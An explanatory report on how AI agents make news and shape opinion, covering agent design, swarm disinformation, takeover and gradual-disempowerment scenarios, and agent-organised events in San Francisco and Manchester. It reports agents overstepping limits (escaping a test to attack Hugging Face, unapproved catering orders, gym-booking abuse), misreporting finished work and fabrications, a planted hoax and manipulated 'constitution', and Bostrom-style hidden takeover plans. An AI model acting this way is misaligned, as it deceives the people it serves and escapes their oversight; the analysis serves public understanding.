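# How autonomous AI agents could make news and influence society

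## What counts as an AI agent making news or influencing society?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a web browser, program code and sometimes a payment card. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it a goal and access to tools. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a free agent program that people can run at home, spread quickly. By that autumn newspapers had covered a party in Manchester credited to an agent, a social network whose members were agents, and a break-in at a technology company that agents had carried out. These stories raise the questions of how far agents can cause public events or change what people think and do, and how much of the credit or blame belongs to their operators.

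### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it to find a room for forty people, it can write a sensible plan or a polite email to a hotel, but it can't send the email. Agent software runs the model in a loop. The operator states a goal, and the software passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model writes a next step, such as a web search for hotels with function rooms. The software carries out the search, adds the results to the text and returns everything to the model, which writes another step. The loop ends when the task is finished, the model produces a request for help, or the software reaches a limit set by the operator, often a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,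 calls agents "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

Schluntz and Zhang distinguish agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model fills in each one. This difference matters a good deal for news because it means nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, a point Tang and Saadé (2026) make about all such systems in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*.

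An agent also needs memory. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next and can read only so much text at once, so the software writes notes to files and feeds them back in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of OpenClaw agents on an isolated server. Each agent had text files holding its name, personality and instructions, which the software gave the model on every turn, and other files for long-term memory and a daily log. The agent could edit all of them, including its own instructions. By default, OpenClaw also prompts the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. In principle, an agent can therefore keep up a correspondence for weeks without a person operating it.

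In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes telling his agent to install whatever software it needed to make phone calls and to call him when it was ready. He went back to writing his article, and as he was finishing, his phone rang and a slightly robotic voice introduced itself.

### What an agent gains from accounts, money and other agents

An agent's tools limit what it can affect. An email account lets it reach strangers, who may well reply as they would to anyone. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran their own accounts, answering routine messages and passing odd ones to their owners, but they needed a lot of human help to open those accounts. A website gives the strangers something to check. A payment method lets the agent make bookings as well as enquiries, so operators tend to restrict it. For example, a friend of Béchard's planned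 to give his agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit. Tang and Saadé warn that tools that carry little risk individually can carry much more when used in sequence. An agent with all three of these tools could email invitations to an event, confirm the details on a web page and pay to hold the room.

Contact with other agents is different because it changes the model's inputs as well as its outputs. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook, a social network for agents. A person verifies the agent by email and with a post on X. The agent then installs an instruction file, which adds a line to the checklist it runs every half hour, telling it to fetch more instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. At each check, the agent reads the feed and may comment or post. The operator has agreed to this, but some of the agent's instructions now come from a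 website the operator does not control.

### How much the agent decides

In this field, "autonomy" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean automation without a human in the loop, and say they do not mean independent will. When an agent "chooses" something, the model's output, rather than a person, determined the result.

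Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role, from directing every step to only watching. They argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this level need not follow from the agent's ability. A very capable agent that must ask permission before each action has little autonomy. To judge who made a piece of news, it helps to ask instead what the agent decided, and the answers fall into three degrees.

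- **The wording only.** Schluntz and Zhang give the example of a program that writes marketing copy and then translates it. People have picked the product, the audience and the order of the steps, and the model supplies the sentences.
- **The means as well.** Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that in August a man told his agent to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and knocked another customer off a waiting list. The man wanted the class, but the method came from the agent.
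- **The goal too.** In a project described in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four agents settled on the aim of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three came. People had still set the agents running and left the choice open to them.

Most agents in ordinary use fall well below the third degree. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million individual actions that agents took through the company's commercial service. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, the data covered one company's customers, and almost half of the actions were software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that someone has set up to get attention. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Emailing a journalist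 is the same kind of action, so most news-making would fall within the 0.8%.

Shapira and colleagues saw something similar when they observed agents closely. People started most of what their agents did. The agents hardly ever used the timer to pursue a goal by themselves and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. The timers were faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but even after the repair the researchers did not see agents use them this way without explicit instructions.

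*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, goes further and lists fully autonomous agents as a category not yet in operation, based on work from 2025. Events in July 2026 complicate that claim. Tuquero recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody told them to attack anyone, but people had set the test they were trying to solve. Even this case therefore belongs to the second degree, although the agents' methods were very far from anything the operator intended.

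### What "the AI did it" can mean

In headlines about agents, "the AI did it" can mean that the software *performed* the act, that it *chose* the act, or only that somebody *credits* it with the act.

An episode in *Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent can perform an act without choosing it. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that a man named Haman Harasha (Haman is the villain in the Book of Esther) was a danger to the owner and to all Jews. The researcher instructed Ash to spread the warning as widely as it could. Ash emailed the defamatory message to everyone on its contact list, and only an unrelated suspension stopped it from posting on Moltbook. The researcher had invented the accusation and ordered the mailing, whereas in the gym case the software both chose and performed the act that made the story.

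Claims that use the third meaning need the most suspicion, since people have reasons to shift credit or blame onto a machine. An event "organised by AI" attracts more coverage than one organised by three enthusiasts, and saying that an agent went rogue may sound better than admitting that it was given too much access. The web page of OpenClaw Manchester (2026) billed a party as organised "entirely by Gaskell", an agent, but the Guardian reporter who attended judged that the agent could not have thrown it independently (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs*).

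Outsiders often cannot check whether an agent was involved in an action. Tang and Saadé observe that a system's users and even its administrators may not know whether a person, an agent or some mixture of the two was acting, because websites record accounts and passwords, and an agent logs in with its operator's. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products in their index do not, by default, disclose to other people that they are AI.

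### Real, staged and fabricated events

An agent can appear in the news because something happened, because someone arranged for something to happen, or because a report describes something that did not happen.

The gym bookings and the Hugging Face break-in are real events in the sense that they affected other people and would have done so even if no reporter had heard of them.

The idea of a staged event comes from the historian Daniel Boorstin, who called it a pseudo-event in *The Image*, his early-1960s book on American news, advertising and celebrity. The passages reprinted in *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances* give it four features. First, it is not spontaneous, because someone has "planned, planted, or incited it". The typical case is an interview, not a train wreck. Second, it is staged mainly to be reported, and its success depends on how widely the media report it. Third, its relation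 to the underlying reality is ambiguous, which makes it interesting. After a train wreck people want to know what happened, while after an interview they wonder whether the speaker meant it. Fourth, it is usually meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Boorstin's example, a hotel celebrates its thirtieth anniversary to present itself as a distinguished institution, and becomes one by holding the celebration.

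The AI Digest gathering fits Boorstin's idea of a pseudo-event rather well. It was worth writing about because its organisers called it the first event ever organised by AI. Like other staged events, it did happen, with 23 people eating pizza in a room in San Francisco, but its significance is doubtful. Boorstin distinguished pseudo-events from propaganda in the same way. As Chris Yogerst explains in *Pseudo-Events in the 21st Century*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a pseudo-event is "an ambiguous truth", while propaganda is "an appealing falsehood".

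Boorstin thought staged events did harm simply by accumulating. He wrote that they "tend to drive spontaneous happenings out of circulation", a line quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Reintroducing Pseudoevents* (2007). If agents make such events easier to arrange, that worry grows. Yogerst also cites the critic Neal Gabler's objection that people sometimes knowingly want the imitation, as a rest from reality. Many guests at a party hosted by a chatbot presumably come for that reason.

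Some events are entirely fabricated. The threat from Haman Harasha never happened, and the agent that relayed it had no way of finding that out. Agents also make smaller false claims without any human deceiving them. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A false report like this matters more in a press release than in a private chat.

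A single story can mix these types. For example, a real gathering staged for publicity may come with a false account of who organised it, so the event and the claim about its organiser need separate checks.

### Four levels of influence

"Influence" covers at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

*Reach* is how many people saw a message. Platforms count it automatically, and Boorstin's staged events succeed by this measure. *Belief* is whether those people changed their minds, which usually takes a survey or an experiment to establish. *Behaviour* is what they then did, such as voting, buying, turning up or complaining. *Decisions by institutions* are the acts of courts, companies, regulators, newsrooms and similar bodies.

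Ash's mailing shows how much the first three can differ. The message reached the agent's whole contact list. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to the researcher behind the hoax to ask about it, which is behaviour. Their beliefs are unknown, because a person may send such a query out of alarm, doubt or irritation at the spam.

The levels don't have to come in order, either. After the Hugging Face attack, Tuquero reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to the company asking it to preserve its records. They acted because the agents had done something the law had to deal with, not because the agents had tried to persuade them. Conversely, a post can reach millions of people without changing any of them or any institution.

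### The pathways

Agents could come to make news or influence society by five main routes:

- **Agents that organise events.** An agent invites people, books a place and courts reporters, and a gathering takes place that otherwise would not have.
- **Agents whose misconduct becomes news.** An agent breaks a rule, harms someone or gets into a system while pursuing an ordinary task, and the coverage and the official response follow from that.
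- **Agents that form publics of their own.** Large numbers of agents post and reply to one another on networks such as Moltbook, and people read the result as a sign of what machines think or intend.
- **Covert campaigns.** An operator uses agents that pose as ordinary people to shift opinion, in the most ambitious version through an agent swarm, meaning many agents with lasting identities that coordinate with little human oversight.
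- **False reports that others relay.** An agent produces or repeats a claim about something that did not happen, and news sites, chatbots or financial markets pass it on or act on it before anyone checks.

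## What do the scenarios predict, and what do they assume?

Writers on AI have developed these pathways into four rather different scenarios: a covert campaign that one operator runs through thousands of agents, a world of agents that deal mostly with one another, a slow cultural change that nobody plans, and an AI that manipulates the public for its own ends. Most of these accounts are conditional arguments, that if agents can do one thing, another will follow, more than they are forecasts. The disagreement is mainly about whether the conditions hold.

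### One operator with thousands of voices

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article by 22 researchers in *Science*, describes an adversary who uses a crowd of AI agents to spread messages. Its argument, set out at more length in a 2025 preprint of the same title, starts with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election. One per cent of users saw 70% of the agency's material, and researchers could measure no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute this failure to human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and argue that language models remove all three limits.

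Whether better tools would help depends on why the Russian campaign failed. They should help if it failed because it was clumsy, but if it failed because posts from strangers seldom change a vote, thousands of more fluent strangers may do no better.

A flood of AI-written posts does not make a swarm. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, who led the work on the Science article, have since helped to turn the idea into something researchers could measure. With them, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, give a swarm five properties, each a matter of degree:

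- *Multiplicity*: there are several agents or personas, not one text generator.
- *Coordination*: their actions serve a shared objective, even if each account looks independent.
- *Persistence*: they keep an identity, a memory or an assigned role over time.
- *Adaptation*: they change what they do in response to users, platforms, rebuttals or events.
- *Collective agency*: the system shares out tasks, passes on information and revises tactics with less continuous human direction than an ordinary campaign needs.

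This excludes accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule, and people who use a chatbot to run several accounts, however much they publish. The same paper ranks AI campaigns by how much they leave to the AI. At the lowest level, people use a model to write and translate posts, and at the next they direct distinct fake personas. Higher up, agents respond to engagement and change their messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest level, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise intermediate objectives. The model chooses only the wording at the lowest level, but in an adaptive campaign it also chooses the means. Even at the highest level, a person or group is normally still behind the campaign.

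Schroeder, Cha and colleagues name five capabilities that would set a swarm apart from older networks of automated accounts. One adversary could run thousands of personas and change their message all at once, while each adapted locally. The agents could map who follows whom, find susceptible communities and address each in its own slang. They could pass for human, which would make them harder to detect because platforms find fake networks largely by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. They could continuously test variants of a message and spread whichever did best. And they could stay in a community for a very long time, since machine time costs little and human opponents get tired. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm cannot improve without a measurable signal such as engagement, and they expect human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term.

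The scenarios describe false consensus in more detail than any other harm. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a swarm that planted one view in many unconnected communities could make a fringe position look like the majority view within days. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst explain in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay for general readers, that the average of many judgements can beat most individual ones because people who judge independently make different errors, which tend to cancel out. If one operator wrote a thousand of the opinions, that operator's errors would not cancel out, and the number of people who seem to agree would be much weaker evidence than it looks.

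A swarm of thousands of personas could also harass a journalist or a dissident, adjusting to the replies and looking like spontaneous outrage. The target might leave public life before analysts had worked out what was happening. If ordinary users come to think that much of what they read online is synthetic, they may trust strangers less, accuse real users of being bots and retreat into private groups. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, says in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that this loss of trust "could empower celebrities" and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. A long campaign might also feed doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices until a postponed election seemed acceptable. Other scenarios include fabricated chatter that ends up in the training data of later models, and messages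 that push selected voters to turn out or stay at home.

Some of these harms do not require the swarm to persuade anyone, or even to stay hidden. According to the paper, some operators may welcome exposure, because the news that a crowd was fake spreads confusion by itself. This makes the scenario harder to test, since a campaign that convinced nobody could still do damage once the press reported it.

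The Science article's claims about these pathways are all conditional. "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear," Kunst told UBC. In a Guardian interview, *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’*, Booth, Schroeder and Kunst (2026) warn that operators could deploy the technology at scale to disrupt the 2028 US presidential election. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and models supply volume.

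### Agents that trade, hire and recruit

In *Import AI 443*, a February 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a scenario that doesn't involve a campaign. He had been reading Moltbook, and he asked what happens when agents have a currency and can trade with each other, when people post paid tasks for agents on such a site, and when agents post paid tasks for people. The last step matters most for public events, because an agent that can hire someone can get posters put up, a room unlocked or a parcel collected.

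Clark calls a site like Moltbook a "giant, shared, read/write scratchpad". An agent's own notes cover only its own work, but on the site it can also read what other agents have written. A new agent could therefore pick up views and habits from agents that stopped running long ago, and large numbers of agents could coordinate by reading the same posts. A developer might also train new models on the site's best discussions, which would spread the influence to agents that never visit.

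The company that runs a model can now cut off a user. Clark expects that control to disappear once open-weight models are good enough to power such agents, after which only the supply of computers would limit their spread. Open-weight models may already be good enough, since some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

The issue ends with a short story that illustrates the mechanism. Someone gives an agent the ordinary goal of producing science-fiction adventures. The agent does so, and also writes essays telling other agents why this is the best sort of content to make. Other agents read the essays and do the same, producing floods of similar material that no human audience asked for. Clark's story is fiction, but the incentive is realistic, since an agent can serve its user's goal by recruiting other agents to it. People in the story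 are excluded more than deceived. They enter online places where agents are deep in conversation and rely on their own agents to interpret, and those agents may be persuaded by the others.

These predictions assume that agents take in what other agents write and act on it, and the evidence Clark began with was thin. In the comments on Import AI, the owner of the bot behind one popular Moltbook post said that a simple script had published it and that the system had "no general-purpose agentic capabilities". Someone, apparently Clark, replied without signing that this changed little, because the interesting thing was a shared site where agents read and write. That is a fair defence of a prediction, but it doesn't show that agents act on what they read there.

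A better example came a month later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, highlighted an episode from the two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues. An outsider persuaded an agent to co-write a constitution for itself in a document the outsider could keep editing, then added invented holidays to it. One of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", led the agent to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down. So an agent can pick up new behaviour from a shared text and then affect other agents. But a person wrote the hostile passages, and Clark concluded that the agents were brittle, about as unreliable as language models had been around 2020.

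### A culture that drifts with nobody steering

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which no one plots to take control. They make parallel arguments about the economy, the state and culture, and the cultural one bears most directly on public opinion. They treat culture as something that evolves, with ideas, habits, stories and values competing and those that spread surviving. Until now all of these have needed human hosts, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence was useful in two ways. Practices that helped people, from recipes to ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because the communities that held them did well. Harmful practices could spread only so far, because an ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost them.

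Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how ideas travelled but left people to write, choose and believe them. AI could take over all of these roles. Once AI systems write, recommend and read, an idea might spread because it is easy for machines to process and pass on, whether or not it benefits people.

Speed is a separate danger, even if the systems only try to please people. Software that generates and tests large amounts of cultural material could find what exploits human biases faster than today's recommendation algorithms do, and it could refine conspiracy theories or absolutist ideologies in the same way. Society builds up what the authors call "antibodies" to such things, as it did with spam email, but it needs time to do so.

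All of this could happen without anyone intending it. People turn to AI companions and tutors because these offer more patience than most humans can. Publishers use AI because it is cheap, and once much of cultural life depends on such systems, people who avoid them are at a disadvantage.

One early case cited is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

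The milder outcome is "relative disempowerment", in which human culture flourishes but loses its central place, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America are producing remarkable work with modern tools while remaining marginal within modern states. In the extreme case, people can neither understand nor influence the culture around them, and ideologies no longer depend on their human followers staying alive.

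The argument assumes that culture stayed tolerable because it depended on human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this protection was far from perfect, and they support the claim more with reasoning than with measurements. Their example of Sydney also counts against the argument, because companies noticed its behavior and now usually adjust their public models to prevent similar behavior.

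Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the harm but none that slows it, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that they may do so because of what they expect AI to do, before it has done much. He compares this to a run on a sound bank, which fails because its customers believe it will. The largest disruption might then come from the public reaction.

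Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies with an interest in replacing workers would use their growing wealth to sway both governments and public opinion. But neither side estimates how strong the push to replace workers and the resistance to it would be, so it is hard to say which would win.

### An AI with ends of its own

The oldest of the four ideas concerns a misaligned AI, one whose objectives differ from those its makers intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it an influential form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter on "cognitive superpowers", Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence.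 Manipulation would help such an AI escape human control, gain support and steer people towards the actions it favoured. An ability counts as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

In the takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and gradually comes to do most of that work. It then prepares in secret, forming a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping if it has to, before it acts openly. An AI at the secret stage would be helpful and probably popular, so the public could learn almost nothing about its aims from its good behaviour.

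The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. He points out that the long growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without a matching advantage in power.

Recent versions assume a less capable AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough, because chatbots already give whoever controls them access to almost a billion people, and because people have engineered revolutions before, at least to some degree. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* links a similar story to a list of dangerous capabilities. It says the course of a takeover can't be predicted, and claims only that such scenarios become possible, not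 that they become likely, once AIs have the capabilities on the list.

### Who holds the goal

The four accounts differ most over whose aim the agents would serve. A swarm is run by a state, a party or a firm, which others can sanction, sue or try to deter. In Clark's scenario, many separate users each have a small and often harmless goal, and nobody chooses the combined effect. Bostrom's scenario is the only one in which the AI itself holds the goal. Nobody directs cultural drift, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, accordingly lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event causing it.

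Real cases could easily mix these scenarios. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe how the Ethiopian government organised a "media army" and mobilised paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad, and they suggest that AI agents could join networks like this one. The state would then set the goal, but many of the people taking part would mean what they said. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises concerns about any power-seeking entity that controls a leading chatbot, which might be a company's chief executive or the AI itself. An outsider might not be able to tell which, because uncovering ten thousand coordinated accounts shows how the agents behaved but not whose purpose they served.

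### Six assumptions

Each scenario depends on some of the following six assumptions, and none depends equally on all of them.

1. *Agents stay on task for weeks.* A swarm has to keep its personas consistent while strangers argue with them, and Bostrom's AI has to follow a secret plan for as long as its preparation takes. Clark's agents can manage with much less, because the shared site stores what they need, and cultural drift requires no long tasks at all. Long trials among hostile strangers would count against the assumption if agents kept dropping their personas, stalling or taking orders from the wrong people. Newer models would have to do no better, though, since agents improve quickly and one generation's failures reveal little about the next.

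2. *Agents can get accounts, money and human hands.* A swarm's operator can supply all three, so for that scenario the question is price. Marcus and colleagues worry about a world in which it "costs pennies to coordinate a fake mob". They would be wrong if identity checks made a fake crowd dearer than hired people. Clark's scenario needs agents that can hold money and find people willing to work for them, and it would suffer if agents with a budget repeatedly failed to get simple jobs done. A misaligned AI has the hardest task, because it must gather resources without its operator noticing, although one that already runs a popular chatbot starts with an audience. Cultural drift needs none of this, as people bring the AI in themselves.

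3. *Agents win attention.* The swarm and the misaligned manipulator need people to notice them. Drift needs AI-made work to become a large share of what people read and watch, whereas Clark's agents can begin with other agents as their only audience. The assumption fails for swarms if their posts circulate mainly among fake accounts, or reach only a narrow group as the Russian ones did in 2016. A simple count of views could mislead, however. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but that this minority overlaps with the journalists, officials and teachers who set the terms of national debate. A fair test has to follow a message offline, to the people who heard it second-hand.

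4. *Attention changes belief or behaviour.* Schroeder, Cha and colleagues concede that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest shifts in attitude, if any. Their co-author Andrea Baronchelli, in *AI swarms could fake public consensus quietly distort democracy*, from City St George's, sees the danger moving from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms. If that's right, showing that a single message persuades nobody does not refute the scenario. A better experiment would show people a false majority and then measure what they think others believe, what they believe themselves and what they do. If none of these moved compared with a control group, the argument about false consensus would fail. A misaligned AI needs more than this, since it must get particular people to take particular actions. Drift is the hardest to test, because it would take years and affect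 whole populations, which leaves nobody to compare them with.

5. *Agents escape detection.* False consensus collapses if readers know that one operator wrote it, so for that harm secrecy is essential. It is also essential for Bostrom's AI, which people could still stop during the covert stage. The loss of trust that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear can happen without it. Clark's agents write in the open, and the difficulty there is that people may not understand what they are reading. Drift also happens in plain view. A lack of known swarms proves very little, because it would look the same whether none existed or investigators had missed them all. The cleaner test is for researchers to plant a campaign of their own, with permission, and see whether platforms find it. If defenders caught such campaigns early and consistently, without mistaking many real users for bots, the assumption would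 be false.

6. *Institutions respond badly.* Electoral bodies, courts, platforms and newsrooms could limit the damage or add to it. During Uganda's 2021 election, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report, Facebook suspended fake accounts with links to the government, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. That episode predates today's agents, but it shows how removing a fake campaign can leave real users with less access to debate. A swarm does its worst political damage only if officials or the public overreact in this way, and Clark's scenario gets out of hand only if regulators find no substitute for the control that companies lose. A misaligned AI needs institutions to miss the warning signs for long enough to finish its preparations. Drift demands most of all, because governments, companies and the public would have to go on failing to correct course for years. A lasting recovery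 of human influence in some field that AI had largely taken over would therefore count heavily against it, and would support Jedlička's view that people push back.

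## Have AI agents organised events that people attended?

AI agents have organised at least two events that people attended. One drew 23 people to a San Francisco park in June 2025, and another drew about 50 to a Manchester hotel in April 2026. Humans did much of the work that the publicity for both events credited to software. Agents can now also advertise paid errands on a website built for the purpose, which in principle gives them another way to get people to a particular place at a particular time. People were organising crowds from far away before agents did, though, and one of the clearest cases involved no AI.

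### Houston, 2016

In May 2016, two groups of demonstrators faced each other outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, Texas, unaware that staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency had advertised both gatherings. On its Heart of Texas Facebook page, which promoted Texan secession and, according to The Texas Tribune (2017), relied on an image of guns and barbecue, the agency announced a noon rally against the "Islamification" of the state. On its United Muslims of America page, it announced a gathering to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021) quotes the US Senate's finding that the agency spent $200 and ran the operation from St Petersburg. The $200 presumably covers the advertising but not the wages.

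Far fewer people attended the two events than saw them advertised. Heart of Texas eventually had more than 250,000 followers, and PolitiFact reports that nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements. University of Texas researchers interviewed people who had been there and concluded that no more than a dozen joined the anti-Islamic rally, according to Hendrix. The Houston broadcaster KHOU reported that nobody directly connected with the page turned up. As many as 100 people came to oppose the rally, mainly because local activists had seen the announcement and mobilised their existing networks.

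The agency chose the dispute, the place and the time, and Texans held the protests. Some people joined the rally because they recognised people or groups among those planning to attend. Brad Limov, one of the researchers, took the difference between the two crowds to mean that "more than social media appeals are required to get people to take action". Local reporters also helped by covering the confrontation, and interviewees said the reporters showed little interest in who had called it. One counter-protester, who learned about the Russians from a photograph on the front page of the New York Times, thought the origin hardly mattered because opposing hateful people was worth doing anyway.

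An agent with a Facebook account and $200 could do most of what the staff in St Petersburg did. The hard part in Houston was getting people who had seen a post to attend, and agents have had the same difficulty.

### Twenty-three people in Dolores Park

AI Village, a project run by the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025 the agents ran for two hours a day. After they raised $2,000 for charity, the operators let them choose their next goal, and they chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

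The agents settled on the goal themselves, but from human suggestions and after a nudge from the operators. According to AI Digest, they first proposed only an interactive story. The operators gently suggested that this was a little underwhelming for a team of advanced models, and the agents then added a 100-person event, an idea someone had sent on Twitter.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the first hours, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides. Another OpenAI model, o3, took charge of finding a venue and began by making up a budget. Over the next 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue. Sonnet sent three and began negotiating over a room before learning that it cost $7,500. The agents had no money, so they tried a public library in Oakland, which didn't answer. None of them could make a phone call, so Sonnet asked the operators to ring the library.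 A visitor in the chat offered to call instead, then pointed out that the agents could book online.

By day 20 the human operators had decided to intervene. They told the agents to stop searching and pick a park, and o3 immediately picked Dolores Park. The operators' instruction was probably the most important decision in the project.

Next, o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. Sonnet took this as an instruction and created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, while several humans told them there was nothing to recover. The other agents tended to accept o3's inventions and record them in their own memories as facts. This weakness is specific to agents that work in teams, and it also made the venue hunt worse.

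Still, the agents did a lot of what an ordinary organiser does. Sonnet built the sign-up form, fixed it when someone reported it was broken, and promoted the event on a Twitter account that gained more than 400 followers. The operators supplied a person to stream the event but left the agents to find someone to run it in person. Sonnet asked for help on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. On 18 June Schiavo read the slides aloud, the 23 guests voted on how the story should branch, and Claude Opus 4 corrected the text live.

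Someone in the chat suggested that the agents order food, Schiavo asked for cheese pizza, and Opus tried to order it. A few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived, but they came from a running group sitting nearby, out of earshot, that happened to have some left over. People watching the stream could reasonably have credited Opus with the delivery, and only someone who was there could have corrected them.

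Publicity for *Resonance* came mostly from the project's own followers rather than newspapers, and people were drawn by its billing as the "first ever AI-organised event". The details come from the operators, who have an obvious interest in claiming that title, although they report the blunders in full. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their clumsiness is poor evidence of what agents can do now. The Manchester party, held nine months later, is somewhat better evidence.

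### Gaskell's party in Manchester

Gaskell was an OpenClaw agent that used Anthropic's models. Its operators instructed it to organise a meetup in Manchester for people interested in OpenClaw. In mid-March 2026 it emailed a Guardian reporter. In the opening of the article that followed, which Carrigan reproduces, the reporter writes that the email praised their contributions to a series called "Reworked" and suggested the meetup as the subject of a feature about relationships between humans and AI.

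Gaskell pitched the event, organised by seven agents under three human overseers, to a journalist at Semafor as well as to the Guardian. The Semafor journalist decided to test the agent. Gaskell produced the first 100 digits of pi on request and, when asked, confirmed that other reporters had received the same "exclusive". It refused to name them, saying that media lists were confidential, but when the journalist asked for the raw logs of its actions, it handed over the names along with some of the emails.

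The logs also included a £1,426 catering order that nobody had approved. Semafor reported that a different agent placed the order and lost its email access as a result, whereas the Guardian attributed it to Gaskell. Semafor's version relies on material the agent supplied, and Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport what they have done. In both accounts, an agent committed people to a large bill without asking them, which is what matters most to an operator.

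Gaskell also wrote to possible sponsors, and some of what it told them was false. It could not secure a venue, so humans found one. On the event's website, OpenClaw Manchester gave the location as the Motel One hotel at the Royal Exchange and listed the hotel as a sponsor alongside two technology firms. About 50 people came on the evening of 1 April. They could hear a keynote about software for estate agents and several shorter talks, enter a raffle, and ask Gaskell questions through an audience-polling service.

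Gaskell did not organise the event alone, although it claimed to have made every decision itself and the website credited it with organising the event "entirely". Its three operators set the goal, and one of them was also billed as a speaker. People found the room, which is most of the difficulty in organising an event of this size. Human overseers could cut off an agent's email, and Semafor reported that one did. Gaskell was also one of seven agents involved.

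Gaskell can be said to have organised the event in a weaker sense. It seems to have chosen whom to approach and what to offer them, and it corresponded with strangers who treated it as an organiser. Many human event managers have a boss who sets the brief and has to step in to help with the venue, and we still say they organised the event. On the scale of autonomy, Gaskell decided the wording and part of the means. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that it was still an experiment, that the agents could not hold enough text in view at once, and that they could not tell a public conversation from a private one.

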